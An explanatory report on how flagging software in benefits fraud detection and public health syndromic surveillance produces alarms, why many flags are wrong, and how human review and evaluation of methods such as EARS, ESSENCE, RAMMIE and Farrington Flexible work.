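# Oversight of machine learning in public health surveillance and benefits fraud detection

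## How flagging systems work and why many flags are wrong

Public health agencies and benefits offices hold far more records than their staff can read, so they use software to pick out a small number of cases for an official to review. A health department uses it to look for signs of an outbreak among thousands of hospital visits, and a benefits office uses it to find claims that may be fraudulent or mistaken. The software's output is called a flag, or an alarm by epidemiologists, who study how disease spreads. Oversight means the measures people use to catch the software's mistakes, which are usually numerous.

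Governments use flagging systems because they lose large sums to overpayments. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays benefits to around 24.3 million people. It overpaid £9.9 billion, or 3.2% of its spending, in the financial year ending 2026, according to its *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026). Because of fraud and error, auditors had by then withheld full approval of the department's accounts for 37 years in a row, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

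Public health departments use syndromic surveillance to detect outbreaks sooner, by watching counts of symptoms or complaints before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. The data can come from emergency department complaints, ambulance logs, drug sales or school absences. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues wrote the guidance *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when fear of terrorism was pushing health departments to build such systems. They acknowledged that nobody had yet established how useful the systems were.

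### From data to appeal

Most of these systems follow the same steps. The software takes in data and computes a risk score for each claim or an expected count for each illness. If a score or count passes a threshold, the software raises a flag. An official reviews the flag, someone makes a decision, and the person affected may appeal.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates using a model to choose which cases to review in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which provides food benefits in the United States. The researchers fitted the model to records from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, using each household's size, income, deductions, shelter costs, benefit amount relative to the maximum, and time since its last approval. They then used it to estimate the probability of a payment error in each 2024 case. Simulated reviewers started with the riskiest case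 and worked down the list until staff time ran out. In such a system, the staffing budget determines the threshold for review, and even the highest-ranked cases may contain no error.

Disease surveillance software compares today's count with the count expected on an ordinary day. Suppose a hospital usually sees 20 patients with stomach complaints on a Tuesday. If the number varies only by chance, 32 or more will turn up on a little under one Tuesday in a hundred, so 32 might serve as the threshold for a flag. But Buehler and colleagues list several things that can distort real baselines, including seasonal patterns, late reports and shop promotions (which shift medicine sales with no change in illness).

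An alarm means only that a number is unusual. Staff look for data errors, break the symptom group down into specific conditions, check other systems, and decide whether to collect new information. They must still judge whether there is an outbreak, and that judgement depends on things the count does not include, such as how severe the illness is and how easily it spreads.

In benefits, the equivalent step is human review, in which an official checks a flag before a decision is made. In *Fraud and Improper Payments*, Thomas (2026), chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, testified to Congress that a "human in the loop" is vital. Thomas cites a definition in which the software only recommends and a person keeps full control of the outcome. Agencies can skip this review, as Michigan's unemployment agency did for almost two years.

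Public health surveillance and benefits fraud detection differ on appeals. A public health alarm is not an accusation against anyone, so there is nobody to appeal it. A benefits decision can stop a claimant's payments, require them to repay past ones or add a penalty. If the decision was wrong, the claimant needs redress, which can mean reinstatement, repayment, compensation or an apology.

### Rules, data matching and machine learning

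People often call all of this software "algorithms", both in law and in public discussion. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law review article on welfare fraud detection, defines an algorithm as any set of mathematical instructions that tells a computer how to complete a task. That definition is fair, but it covers at least three kinds of system that go wrong in different ways.

The simplest flagging systems use hand-written rules. A programmer turns a regulation into conditions, and the software flags any claim that breaks one. The risk is that the programmer translates the regulation incorrectly. Gilman reports that programmers in Colorado mistranslated at least 900 state requirements into code, which led to hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, including denials of health care to pregnant women.

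Data matching compares records from two sources and flags people whose records disagree. Its accuracy depends on whether the linked records belong to the same person. From 2018 the US Social Security Administration used a commercial product, Accurint, to look for undeclared property among people on a benefit for poor elderly and disabled people. Accurint matched on first and last name alone, although a quarter of the US Hispanic population shares 26 surnames. A government audit that Gilman cites found false matches in 7% of search results and correct matches that affected eligibility in 4.6%.

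Even a correct match may not show fraud. Thomas describes a preliminary comparison of death records with records of a health insurance tax credit, which found more than 58,000 dead recipients. In 7,000 of those cases, the person had died before enrolling, which looks very suspicious. Enrolling and then dying is not fraud, so the other 51,000 or so cases need more investigation.

A machine-learning model is a program that scores cases using a rule that software has fitted to past cases, rather than one a person wrote by hand. The food benefits study used gradient-boosted decision trees, a common choice. The software builds many small trees of yes-or-no questions, each correcting errors left by the trees before it, and adds up their answers. The sum can predict well, but it doesn't come with a reason that an official could put in a letter.

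How a person can contest a flag depends on the kind of system that produced it. If a written rule is wrong, someone who can read it can point out the error. A pay slip or a property deed may be enough to correct a false match between records. A learned model can give a household a high score even when every fact in its file is correct, because the household resembles others that had problems before. Some of the most notorious failures, including those in Michigan and Australia, involved rules and data matching with no sign of machine learning, so they are evidence about careless automation in general.

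### The base rate problem

A decent system can still produce mostly wrong flags, as an invented example shows. An imagined office has 100,000 claims, and 2% of them are fraudulent, which is the base rate of fraud. The software flags 60% of the fraudulent claims, which is its sensitivity, and 5% of the legitimate ones.

The software flags 60% of the fraudulent claims and only 5% of the legitimate ones, but most of its flags are wrong because legitimate claims far outnumber fraudulent ones. Of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, it flags 1,200 and misses 800, which are false negatives. It also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 legitimate claims, which are false positives. Precision, which epidemiologists call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 1,200 out of 6,100, or about 20%, so about four in five of the people flagged made legitimate claims.

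The general relation is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The false positive rate here is the share of legitimate claims that the software flags, which is 5% in the example. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 80%. A vendor will prefer to publish the 5%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this software classifies 94.3% of claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would score 98%.

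Something similar happened in California early in the pandemic. Gilman, drawing on a complaint by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, reports that a commercial scoring product called Fraud Detect flagged 1.1 million of ten million unemployment claims. The state suspended benefits for all of those claimants and later cleared more than 600,000 of them. Precision was therefore at most about 45%, and lower if any of the remaining claims were legitimate. Yet by the same figures, the product flagged only about 6% or 7% of legitimate claims. Fraud was also unusually common during the pandemic, when a federal estimate put it at 11% to 15% of all unemployment benefits paid, and precision would have been much lower at an ordinary base rate.

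Base rates vary greatly between benefits and depend on what an agency counts. DWP found an overpayment in 21 of every 100 claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, but in only 2 of every 100 for the State Pension. If the invented software were used on a benefit where 21% of claims are overpaid, and any overpayment counted as a hit, its precision would rise from 20% to 76% without the software being any better. Those overpayments also include honest mistakes by claimants and mistakes by DWP itself, so 76% precision for overpayment is a poor guide to how often a flag finds fraud. An agency that advertises a good hit rate should be asked what it counted as a hit.

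### Moving the threshold

Outbreaks are much rarer than benefit fraud, so a larger share of outbreak alarms is likely to be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health department tests 200 illness counts every day, perhaps ten symptom groups at each of 20 hospitals, and that each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That makes 73,000 tests and about 730 false alarms a year. If the system also detects five real outbreaks, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is right.

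Two false alarms a day are tolerable if an epidemiologist can dismiss each in ten minutes, but not if each one sends a team into the field. Buehler and colleagues accepted that the predictive value of a bioterrorism alarm would "remain near zero" as long as attacks stayed extremely unlikely, and they treated false alarms as an unavoidable part of surveillance.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would bring the 730 false alarms down to 73. It would also delay the detection of outbreaks that build slowly, and small ones might never trigger an alarm. The invented benefits office faces the same trade:

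| Threshold | Frauds flagged | Frauds missed | Legitimate claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,600 | 400 | 14,700 | 10% |
| Middle | 1,200 | 800 | 4,900 | 20% |
| High | 600 | 1,400 | 980 | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle setting to the low one catches 400 more frauds but puts 9,800 more legitimate claimants under suspicion. Somebody has to decide whether that is worth it, because the question can't be settled with statistics alone. The only way to reduce both missed frauds and wrongly flagged claimants at once is to change the system itself. Buehler and colleagues suggest adding a new type of data or a better detection method, for instance.

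False negatives also go unseen. A proper investigation will eventually reveal that a flag was wrong, but a missed fraud looks like a legitimate claim. To measure sensitivity, an agency needs an independent way to find the cases the software missed. For outbreaks, that can mean recording how every known outbreak was discovered, including those that doctors reported by phone.

DWP bases its national estimates of benefit fraud on a random sample of claims. The sample contained 13,043 claims, about 0.05% of those in payment for the benefits under review, according to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026). Random checks can also test a flagging system. Officials review a control sample of randomly chosen cases in exactly the same way as flagged ones. If they find fraud at the same rate in both groups, the software is no better than chance at picking out fraud.

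### Where the fraud labels come from

In practice, nobody knows which claims are fraudulent, although the examples so far have assumed that somebody does. This is a serious problem for a machine-learning model, which needs past cases with the correct answer recorded as a label. Ideally, the labels would come from thorough investigation of a random sample, but they mostly come from whatever the agency happened to investigate. DWP says that its own fraud investigations often start from referrals, risk indicators and intelligence.

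*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the general problem of selective labels, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases. If an office has spent ten years investigating market traders, its files will contain many fraudulent market traders and hardly any fraudulent accountants, however common fraud is among accountants. A model fitted to those files will send investigators back to market traders, and the fraud they find there will be added to the files for the next model.

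*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) describes a Dutch welfare model that labels a person 1 if a municipality demanded repayment of unlawful welfare and 0 otherwise. The people labeled 0 must include honest people, people who cheated successfully and people whom nobody ever looked at. A good test score therefore means that the model reproduces the municipalities' past enforcement, which may or may not resemble the pattern of fraud.

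Timing can also distort a model's results. When a municipality finds against someone, it stops the payments and that person's income falls. A model given the later income figure could "predict" the finding from the drop in income it caused. The researchers avoided this by using only personal data from before January 2015 and only findings from after it.

Scores used outside benefits can also measure something other than what they are said to measure. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports an audit of a Latin American government's model that scored children for risk. Officials presented the score as a child's vulnerability, but the model estimated how close the child was to being separated from the family, which is an administrative step. Even at predicting separation, it missed roughly one in four of the children whom the authorities did separate.

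If a flag leads to a sanction without a real investigation, the labels used to train the next model become less accurate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines fraud detection in which nobody verifies the flagged cases. The next model then treats as fraud every case the old model flagged, rightly or wrongly, as well as the frauds it missed. A benefits office can avoid this problem by investigating its flags properly, but with or without investigations, it learns nothing about the claims it never flagged.

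Records do not clearly separate fraud from other improper payments. Fraud legally requires intent, and Thomas points out that in the United States a court or other adjudicator has to decide whether it occurred. Improper payments are a much broader category that includes payments caused by error alone. For its statistics, DWP classes an overpayment as fraud if the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand the effect on their entitlement and there is evidence *or suspicion* of fraudulent intent. DWP also assumes fraud if a claimant does not send in requested evidence and the claim ends, and it generally does so if a claimant stops responding to the review.

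Some of those people are surely hiding something, but others may be ill or unable to find a bank statement. DWP looks at the missing-evidence cases again after four months, and it recently began removing the assumed fraud when people return to Universal Credit with evidence that checks out. That change alone took £130 million off the previous year's estimate of Universal Credit fraud. DWP says that these figures do not measure proven fraud. It still compiles them far more carefully than most agencies compile their case files, since it starts from a random sample. A model trained on files that record confusion and silence as fraud will flag people who are confused or do not reply.

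### Who pays for a wrong flag

In surveillance, a false positive mostly burdens the agency that raised it. An epidemiologist loses an hour or a day, hospital staff may have to pull records, and the public may worry for nothing. Buehler and colleagues add that after enough false alarms, a department may fail to respond to a real one.

In benefits, a false positive can cost a household income. Such errors "can delay or deny payments to rightful recipients", in Thomas's words, and California suspended payments before anyone had cleared the claims. A health department that sets its threshold too low overwhelms its own staff, so it has a strong reason to correct it. A benefits office that suspends payments because of a flag suffers little from each mistake, at least until complaints and lawsuits arrive, because the harm falls on claimants, who do not set the threshold.

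Human reviewers are supposed to catch wrong flags before they cause harm. At a precision of 20%, a reviewer who agrees with every flag will be wrong four times in five, so review helps only if reviewers often disagree with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes that less likely. Experimenters have tried to measure this bias among officials. Gilman quotes a journalist's account of Indian welfare systems that wrongly recorded living people as dead and slum dwellers as car owners, and struck them off. These people had to prove their entitlement, and even when they did, officials often sided with the algorithm.

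A claim that "a human makes the final decision" therefore settles very little by itself. To judge any real deployment, one has to ask:

1. How many of its flags were false positives, and did anyone measure this?
2. What did the human review consist of, and how often did it overturn a flag?
3. Who was accountable for the errors?
4. How could the people affected find out about a decision and appeal against it?

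## Emergency-department surveillance in the United States: testing the alarm methods

American health departments built much of their syndromic surveillance because they feared a biological attack. In the late 1990s, researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research were searching records of military clinic visits for outbreaks. A team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory was doing the same with civilian data, such as emergency visits and school absences. The two groups began working together as 1 January 2000 approached, in case bioterrorists struck around that date. Their software is called ESSENCE. Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021), who develop it, describe its history in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*.

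Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Health departments wanted a detection tool they could set up immediately, but most methods needed at least five years of past counts. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) offered the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), which can start with a week of data, as Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005) explain in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*. By 2007–2008, 43 of the 52 health departments that answered the survey *Syndromic Surveillance Practice in the United States* were running some form of syndromic surveillance.

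CDC now runs a National Syndromic Surveillance Program, which adopted ESSENCE as its standard software in 2014. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85% of US emergency departments take part, and data from a visit are available for analysis within 24 hours. Some states have their own ESSENCE installations. Florida's received records of more than 15 million emergency and urgent care visits in 2025, and 99% of the sites reported at least every two hours, according to the Florida Department of Health (2026).

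ESSENCE sorts emergency-department visits into groups by searching each patient's recorded complaint for weighted keywords. "Nausea" or "vomiting", for example, puts a visit in the gastrointestinal group. Alarm methods then apply statistical tests to each group's daily count. People wrote the keyword rules and chose the alarm thresholds, so little in the core of the system counts as machine learning.

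Some health departments have begun to add machine learning. *Leveraging machine learning and time series analysis for early detection and prediction* (Gupta, 2025) describes how Boston's health department used it on symptom data to find anomalies and geographic hotspots, and then sent resources to those areas. CDC's *Public Health Data Strategy* sets a 2026 goal of using AI to compare at least three data sources, but this goal isn't evidence that the method works.

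### From a count to an alarm

EARS has three methods, called C1, C2 and C3, that compare today's count with a very short baseline. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* gives the formulas. The first is:

C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) ÷ standard deviation of those 7 days

The standard deviation measures how much the counts usually vary. C1 raises an alarm if the result is above 3. C2 has the same formula and threshold, but it skips the two most recent days and takes its baseline from the seven days before them, so that the first days of an outbreak don't inflate the baseline. C3 adds up three days of C2 values, which makes it better suited to a slow rise:

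C3 = max(0, C2 today − 1) + max(0, C2 yesterday − 1) + max(0, C2 the day before − 1)

C3 raises an alarm above 2.

A hypothetical hospital normally sees 14 patients with respiratory complaints every Monday and one fewer each day until Sunday, when it sees 8. Its normal counts over any seven consecutive days have a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 2.16. An outbreak begins one Wednesday, and the hospital sees 15 patients that day, 16 on Thursday and 18 on Friday, instead of the usual 12, 11 and 10.

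| Day | Patients | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 15 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.24 |
| Thursday | 16 | 1.73 | 2.31 | 2.17 (alarm) |
| Friday | 18 | 1.87 | 3.24 (alarm) | 4.41 (alarm) |

On Friday, C2 is (18 − 11) ÷ 2.16, or 3.24. C1 raises no alarm on any of the three days. By Friday its baseline includes the high counts from Wednesday and Thursday, which raise the mean to 12.1 and the standard deviation to 3.13.

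C2 is the most widely used alarm method in the world, according to Burkom, Elbert and colleagues (2014), in *Analytic Biosurveillance Methods for Resource-Limited Settings*. It raises an alarm when a daily count is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If counts followed a bell curve and the department knew their true mean and standard deviation, chance alone would trigger an alarm about once in 740 days. But C2 estimates both from only seven daily counts, and because those estimates are rough, a chance alarm comes about once in 65 days. ESSENCE uses a 28-day baseline to make its alarms steadier.

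An exponentially weighted moving average replaces today's count with a blend of recent ones:

smoothed count today = ω × today's count + (1 − ω) × smoothed count yesterday

If the weight ω is 0.4, today's count makes up 40% of the smoothed count, yesterday's 24% and the previous day's 14.4%. The method subtracts the baseline mean from the smoothed count and divides the result by the standard deviation × √(ω ÷ (2 − ω)). The square-root factor reduces the standard deviation because an average varies less than a single day's count. A low ω helps the method pick up gradual rises, while a high ω makes it respond faster to a sudden spike.

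None of these formulas allows for the day of the week. In the invented hospital, C2 would raise an alarm at 18 patients on any day, provided the baseline week was ordinary. If counts vary at random around each weekday's usual figure, 18 or more patients would turn up on about 17% of Mondays but only 0.2% of Sundays. Regression deals with this by estimating a separate expected count for each day:

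expected count = constant + weekday effect + month effect + holiday effect + long-term trend

The software fits these effects to past counts, then calculates the probability of a count at least as high as today's if the expected count is right. It raises an alarm when that probability is low enough. This method is closer to machine learning than the others, though it models ordinary days and uses no examples labeled as outbreaks.

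However, regression needs a long history of data. Burkom and colleagues explain that ESSENCE uses baselines of weeks because many of its data feeds have been stable for less than a year and because users will not wait several minutes for an answer.

### Tests with invented outbreaks

Measuring sensitivity requires outbreaks with known dates, and biological attacks are too rare to provide enough of them. In *Measuring Outbreak-Detection Performance By Using Controlled Feature Set Simulations*, Mandl, Reis and Cassa cite an accidental anthrax release from a Soviet weapons plant in 1979 and the 2001 anthrax letters, neither of which left data in the form that surveillance systems use. Natural outbreaks are more common but hard to identify with certainty. In *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 63 evaluations and found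 no standard definition of an outbreak. Experts who look at the same data sometimes disagree about whether there was one.

Researchers therefore often add simulated patients to real daily counts. They control how many patients they add, how long the outbreak lasts and how quickly it builds, and they know exactly when it began.

The health department for Seattle and King County ran a large test of this kind, which Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007) report in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*. They used counts from nine emergency departments for four conditions, which gave four series averaging from 2 to 60 visits a day. They designed 310 outbreaks that added between 5 and 50 cases over 1 to 32 days, with shapes copied from historical epidemics such as measles and Ebola. They started each outbreak on 183 different dates in each series,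 which made 226,920 datasets.

For a fair comparison, each method's threshold was set so that it raised an alarm on 1% of days with no added outbreak. Regression, with three years of history, detected 54% of the outbreaks. The two moving averages detected 45% and 41%, and the three EARS charts between 34% and 39%.

Even regression, the best method, did badly where counts were high. It detected 85% of outbreaks in the series that averaged 2 visits a day but only 28% in the one that averaged 60. When visits for flu-like illness doubled for one day, from 35 to 70, regression caught the rise 84% of the time, but it missed most one-day rises of 20 visits, an increase of more than half. Jackson and colleagues point out that a doctor, or an epidemiologist looking at a chart, would probably notice the surges these methods catch anyway.

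The 54% is also somewhat inflated, because any alarm during an outbreak counted as a detection. A method that raised alarms at random on 1% of days would have "detected" about 27% of the 32-day outbreaks. Jackson and colleagues warned that better results for long outbreaks were partly luck.

Hutwagner and colleagues earlier reported much higher sensitivities for the EARS charts, of 60% for C1, 71% for C2 and 82% for C3. But they tested the charts on entirely artificial counts, with different outbreaks and looser thresholds. In their test, C3 flagged almost 5% of the days without an outbreak, compared with an alarm rate of 1% in Seattle. Jackson and colleagues thought that rates of 3% to 5%, common in earlier studies, would lead staff to ignore alarms.

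A later comparison shows how much the choice of method matters. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017) tested 21 methods on 231,000 artificial series of weekly counts in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*. The false positive rate ran from 0.7% to 59.9%. They give the range for the share of outbreaks detected as 43.3% to 88.7%, although the highest figure in their main results is 84.4%. A few of the methods show the trade-off:

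| Method | False positive rate | Outbreaks detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal regression (negative binomial) | 0.7% | 44.8% | 68.4% |
| Improved Farrington (also regression) | 1.0% | 43.3% | 58.3% |
| EARS C2 | 8.5% | 68.0% | 25.1% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 23.6% |
| Cumulative sum with regression | 44.2% | 84.4% | 9.9% |
| OutbreakP | 59.9% | 70.4% | 6.5% |

In most of the table, methods that miss fewer outbreaks raise more false alarms, but some methods do worse on both measures. OutbreakP raised over five times as many false alarms as Bayes 3 and found fewer outbreaks. The setting chosen for the EARS charts should have kept the false positive rate to 1% or less, but the actual rate was 6.9% to 8.5%, so a department can't assume it will get the nominal rate. The high proportion of simulated weeks that fell within an outbreak, 6.2%, also inflates the precision figures.

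How well these results apply to real outbreaks is uncertain. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that an invented outbreak may be unrealistic, and that real background counts probably contain natural outbreaks that the test treats as noise. They also note that the imaginary patients are added directly to the daily count. A real patient first has to go to a participating hospital, and the software then has to sort the complaint into the right group. A simulation can therefore rank the alarm formulas, but it leaves out several ways a whole system can miss an outbreak.

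### Checking the alarms

Buehler and colleagues wrote CDC's 2004 framework to get health departments to collect the missing evidence from their own work. They recommend that departments record how many alarms they get at a given threshold, what staff did about each one, how much effort that took and what response followed. Departments would also count the outbreaks they found late.

The framework measures the time from when people are exposed to a disease to when officials intervene. That interval includes the first symptoms, the hospital visit, the arrival of the data, the alarm and the decision to investigate. This is a stricter test than timing only the software's alarm, because an early alarm doesn't prevent illness unless someone acts on it. Buehler and colleagues count a system as useful for outbreak detection only if it helps find outbreaks early enough for an effective response.

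This is fairly weak oversight, because the framework is a set of recommendations and relies on busy departments to keep records that may show their system in a poor light. *The use of syndromic surveillance for decision-making during the H1N1 pandemic* reports that evaluators have neglected parts of the framework, especially whether the data helped anyone make a decision. The gap persists in newer work. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of systems that use sources such as medicine sales and telephone advice lines, and at least seven did not report any public health response.

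Staff do not investigate every alarm. Burkom and colleagues, writing in 2014 about tools for poorer countries, said that "many alerts are not investigated at all". They preferred the term "background alarm" to "false alarm" because nobody can call an alarm false without having checked it. Uninvestigated alarms also make precision impossible to calculate, and some of them may have been real.

### Three years of alarms in New York

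New York City's health department reviewed every vomiting and diarrhea alarm from November 2001 to August 2004 in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues. Of the 236 alarms, 98 covered the whole city and 138 pointed to a cluster around a hospital or ZIP code. Staff had documented only 20 of the investigations in writing.

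Seventy-three of the citywide alarms came during the annual waves of norovirus and rotavirus, two common stomach viruses. One more increase, after the August 2003 blackout, was probably real. None of the 138 local alarms led to the discovery of an outbreak. Over the same period, the department learned by other means of 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that each sickened more than ten people, and the surveillance system had detected none of them.

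In 36 of the 49, few or none of the patients had gone to an emergency department, so no alarm formula could have helped. In two more, many of the patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the other 11, patients went to New York emergency departments, but some chose hospitals outside the system and others arrived over days or weeks. Twice, hospital staff logged a group of patients under a label like "school incident", which the software could not match to any symptom.

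One outbreak made 150 children at a school ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency department. A doctor there reported the outbreak that day. The hospital was not part of the surveillance system, so the researchers obtained its data and reran the analysis with them included. The software found a statistically significant cluster of six diarrhea cases in the school's ZIP code, compared with an expected 0.2. But 24 of the 138 local clusters had ranked higher, and Balter and colleagues concluded that staff would probably not have investigated this one.

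The software tested vomiting and diarrhea separately and grouped all ages together, which diluted a sudden rise in sick schoolchildren. Running separate tests for four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have avoided this and produced stronger alarms, but it would also have added 296 alarms a year.

Human review in New York was serious but slow. An analyst and a doctor decided together how far to investigate each alarm. Staff could call the hospital, compare medicine sales and ask for that day's patient log, but most patients had gone home before anyone could take a sample. When vomiting cases rose to 1,803 over two days in February 2004, against an expected 1,487, the department sent 20 sample kits to clinics. Ten came back, and four tested positive for a norovirus, but the results arrived six weeks after the investigation began. When an alarm was less striking, staff often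 waited until the next day to see whether the rise continued, which used up the time the system was supposed to save.

These findings cover one city, one type of illness and an early version of the system, which initially captured only 57% of emergency visits. The system might have done better with localized respiratory outbreaks, but Balter and colleagues had too few reports of them to tell. Still, 0 out of 49 is hard to attribute to chance, and it fits what is known about how outbreaks are usually found. Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003), in *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, looked at 1,099 outbreaks that CDC investigated between 1988 and 1999. Health care providers and hospital infection control staff had reported 36% of them, and health departments another 30%.

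### Tracking known threats

Defenders of these systems now mostly defend them for uses other than early detection. Burkom and colleagues write that ESSENCE has outgrown the "Early Notification" in its name. In their view, its alarms direct the attention of a small staff, and successful users value them more for following events they already know about or suspect. Health departments used ESSENCE to follow the 2009 flu pandemic and to watch for carbon monoxide poisoning after Hurricane Irma in 2017. Sessions at a national symposium in February 2026 covered bird flu, drug use, violence and environmental hazards, according to CDC's *Advancing Syndromic Surveillance Through Connection* (2026).

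ESSENCE can also find individual patients. In 2018, the health department in Maricopa County, Arizona, was using it to search for signs of Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease not normally found there. The search flagged a child's record, and staff called the hospital, which reversed a medication decision that might have been fatal. Florida identified more than 2,200 cases of reportable diseases through ESSENCE in 2025.

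This is a reasonable defense, and New York's experience supports part of it, since the citywide alarms did follow the seasonal viruses. But the evidence is mostly success stories, many chosen by the software's developers. Measuring the precision of the Florida searches would require the number of records staff had to check, as well as the number of cases found. Tracking can also mislead. *The Effectiveness of U.S. Public Health Surveillance Systems for Situational Awareness*, a retrospective analysis of the 2009 pandemic, questions the common belief that children and young adults were at higher risk of severe illness. That criticism applies to American flu surveillance as a whole, not only to emergency-department data.

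Health officials also value the reassurance of a day without alarms. New York's health department used its system this way during the anthrax attacks and the 2004 Republican convention. Buehler and colleagues would accept such reassurance only from a system shown to detect outbreaks of the kind and size that officials are ruling out. By that standard, New York could reasonably rule out a large citywide surge in emergency visits, but not an outbreak like the one at the school.

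## Syndromic surveillance in England: how people sort the alarms

In New York, an analyst and a doctor decided case by case how far to pursue an alarm. England's national service has a written procedure for that decision, with scores for each alarm and a database for recording the outcome.

The service began in the late 1990s as a pilot in the West Midlands, when a telephone helpline faxed epidemiologists its weekly counts of "cold or flu" calls. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) now runs it nationally, as Public Health England and the Health Protection Agency did before. *The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of about ten people who receive anonymous data every day from emergency departments, ambulance dispatchers, family doctors (separately for working hours and out of hours)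 and the NHS 111 helpline, which people can phone or use online. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team analyzes more than 200,000 patient contacts and assesses more than 50 alarms each working day.

### The scored assessment

The procedure dates from the 2012 London Olympics and Paralympics. Software tested nearly 4,000 counts a day during the Games, and a report full of unexplained alarms would have been "of little use to the incident directors", according to the Health Protection Agency's *Syndromic Surveillance Report London 2012 Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2013).

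The software filtered the alarms, and a scientist scored those that remained. If an alarm still looked important, a consultant epidemiologist assessed it too. The team then sent a bulletin, due by 3 p.m., with a color-coded table of counts. Green meant a normal count, and amber meant a count above the expected range. A cell turned red only if staff judged the rise important.

In *Novel public health risk assessment process developed to support syndromic surveillance*, Smith, Elliot and colleagues (2016) report that the software analyzed 350,674 counts between 2 July and 12 September 2012 and raised 4,118 alarms. Staff turned 122 of these into alerts for the incident directors, who therefore received fewer than two alerts a day instead of about 56 alarms.

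The agency kept the procedure after the Games. Lake, Colón-González and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service*, describe it in detail. An analyst gives each alarm 0 to 3 points on each of four questions:

1. How large is the excess over the expected count?
2. Is the alarm a repeat of a recent one?
3. Do several data sources show the rise at once?
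4. Does the rise run against the national trend?

If the total passes a set value, the analyst usually brings in a consultant epidemiologist. The consultant considers whether the rise is odd for the season, clustered in one place, concentrated in one age group or accompanied by more severe illness. The decision is then "Alert", "Monitor" or "No-action". The scores inform this decision but don't determine it. Analysts gave alarms that became alerts an average of 6.8 points out of 12, compared with 5.0 for those that led to no action, but some low-scoring alarms also became alerts.

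Very few alarms got that far once the Games were over:

| Period | Alarms | Alerts | Alarms per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2012 | 4,118 | 122 | 34 |
| August 2013 to October 2015 | 67,505 | 62 | 1,089 |

The two rows may not count quite the same thing, because Olympic directors probably wanted to hear about smaller anomalies than a health department would in an ordinary winter. In the later period, staff also marked 380 alarms for monitoring. Including these, about 0.7% of alarms led to some response. *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar figure of 0.8% for alarms that result in public health action.

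Analysts can also add events that the software did not flag. About one record in a thousand was added by hand, for instance after an analyst noticed a change on a chart that had triggered no alarm. These additions were about as common as alerts.

### RAMMIE and Farrington Flexible

During the Games, the agency used a different statistical method for almost every data source. In 2013 it introduced a single method, RAMMIE ("rising activity, multi-level mixed effects, indicator emphasis"), and the service was still using it in 2024. RAMMIE is a regression, like the best method in the Seattle test. It adjusts for how much data arrived each day and models local, regional and national counts together. A count can trigger an alarm if it is high for the time of year or has risen sharply in recent days.

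UKHSA uses another regression, Farrington Flexible, for weekly counts of confirmed infections. It normally draws on five years of data and gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the expected count. It expresses each result as a score:

exceedance score = (observed count − expected count) ÷ (threshold − expected count)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alarm. If the expected count is 40 and the threshold is 60, a week with 65 cases scores (65 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 1.25.

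*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* tested both methods on artificial counts that imitated the 12,000 or more series the English service analyzes every day. Among methods with a specificity above 90%, meaning they raised no alarm on more than 90% of days without an outbreak, Farrington Flexible had the highest specificity and sensitivity. RAMMIE had the highest probability of detection and typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier.

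The researchers defined sensitivity as the share of outbreak *days* with an alarm, and probability of detection as the chance of at least one alarm during an outbreak. Farrington Flexible missed more outbreaks than RAMMIE, especially small ones, but it was more sensitive because it kept raising alarms once it had detected an outbreak. RAMMIE's alarms were more intermittent.

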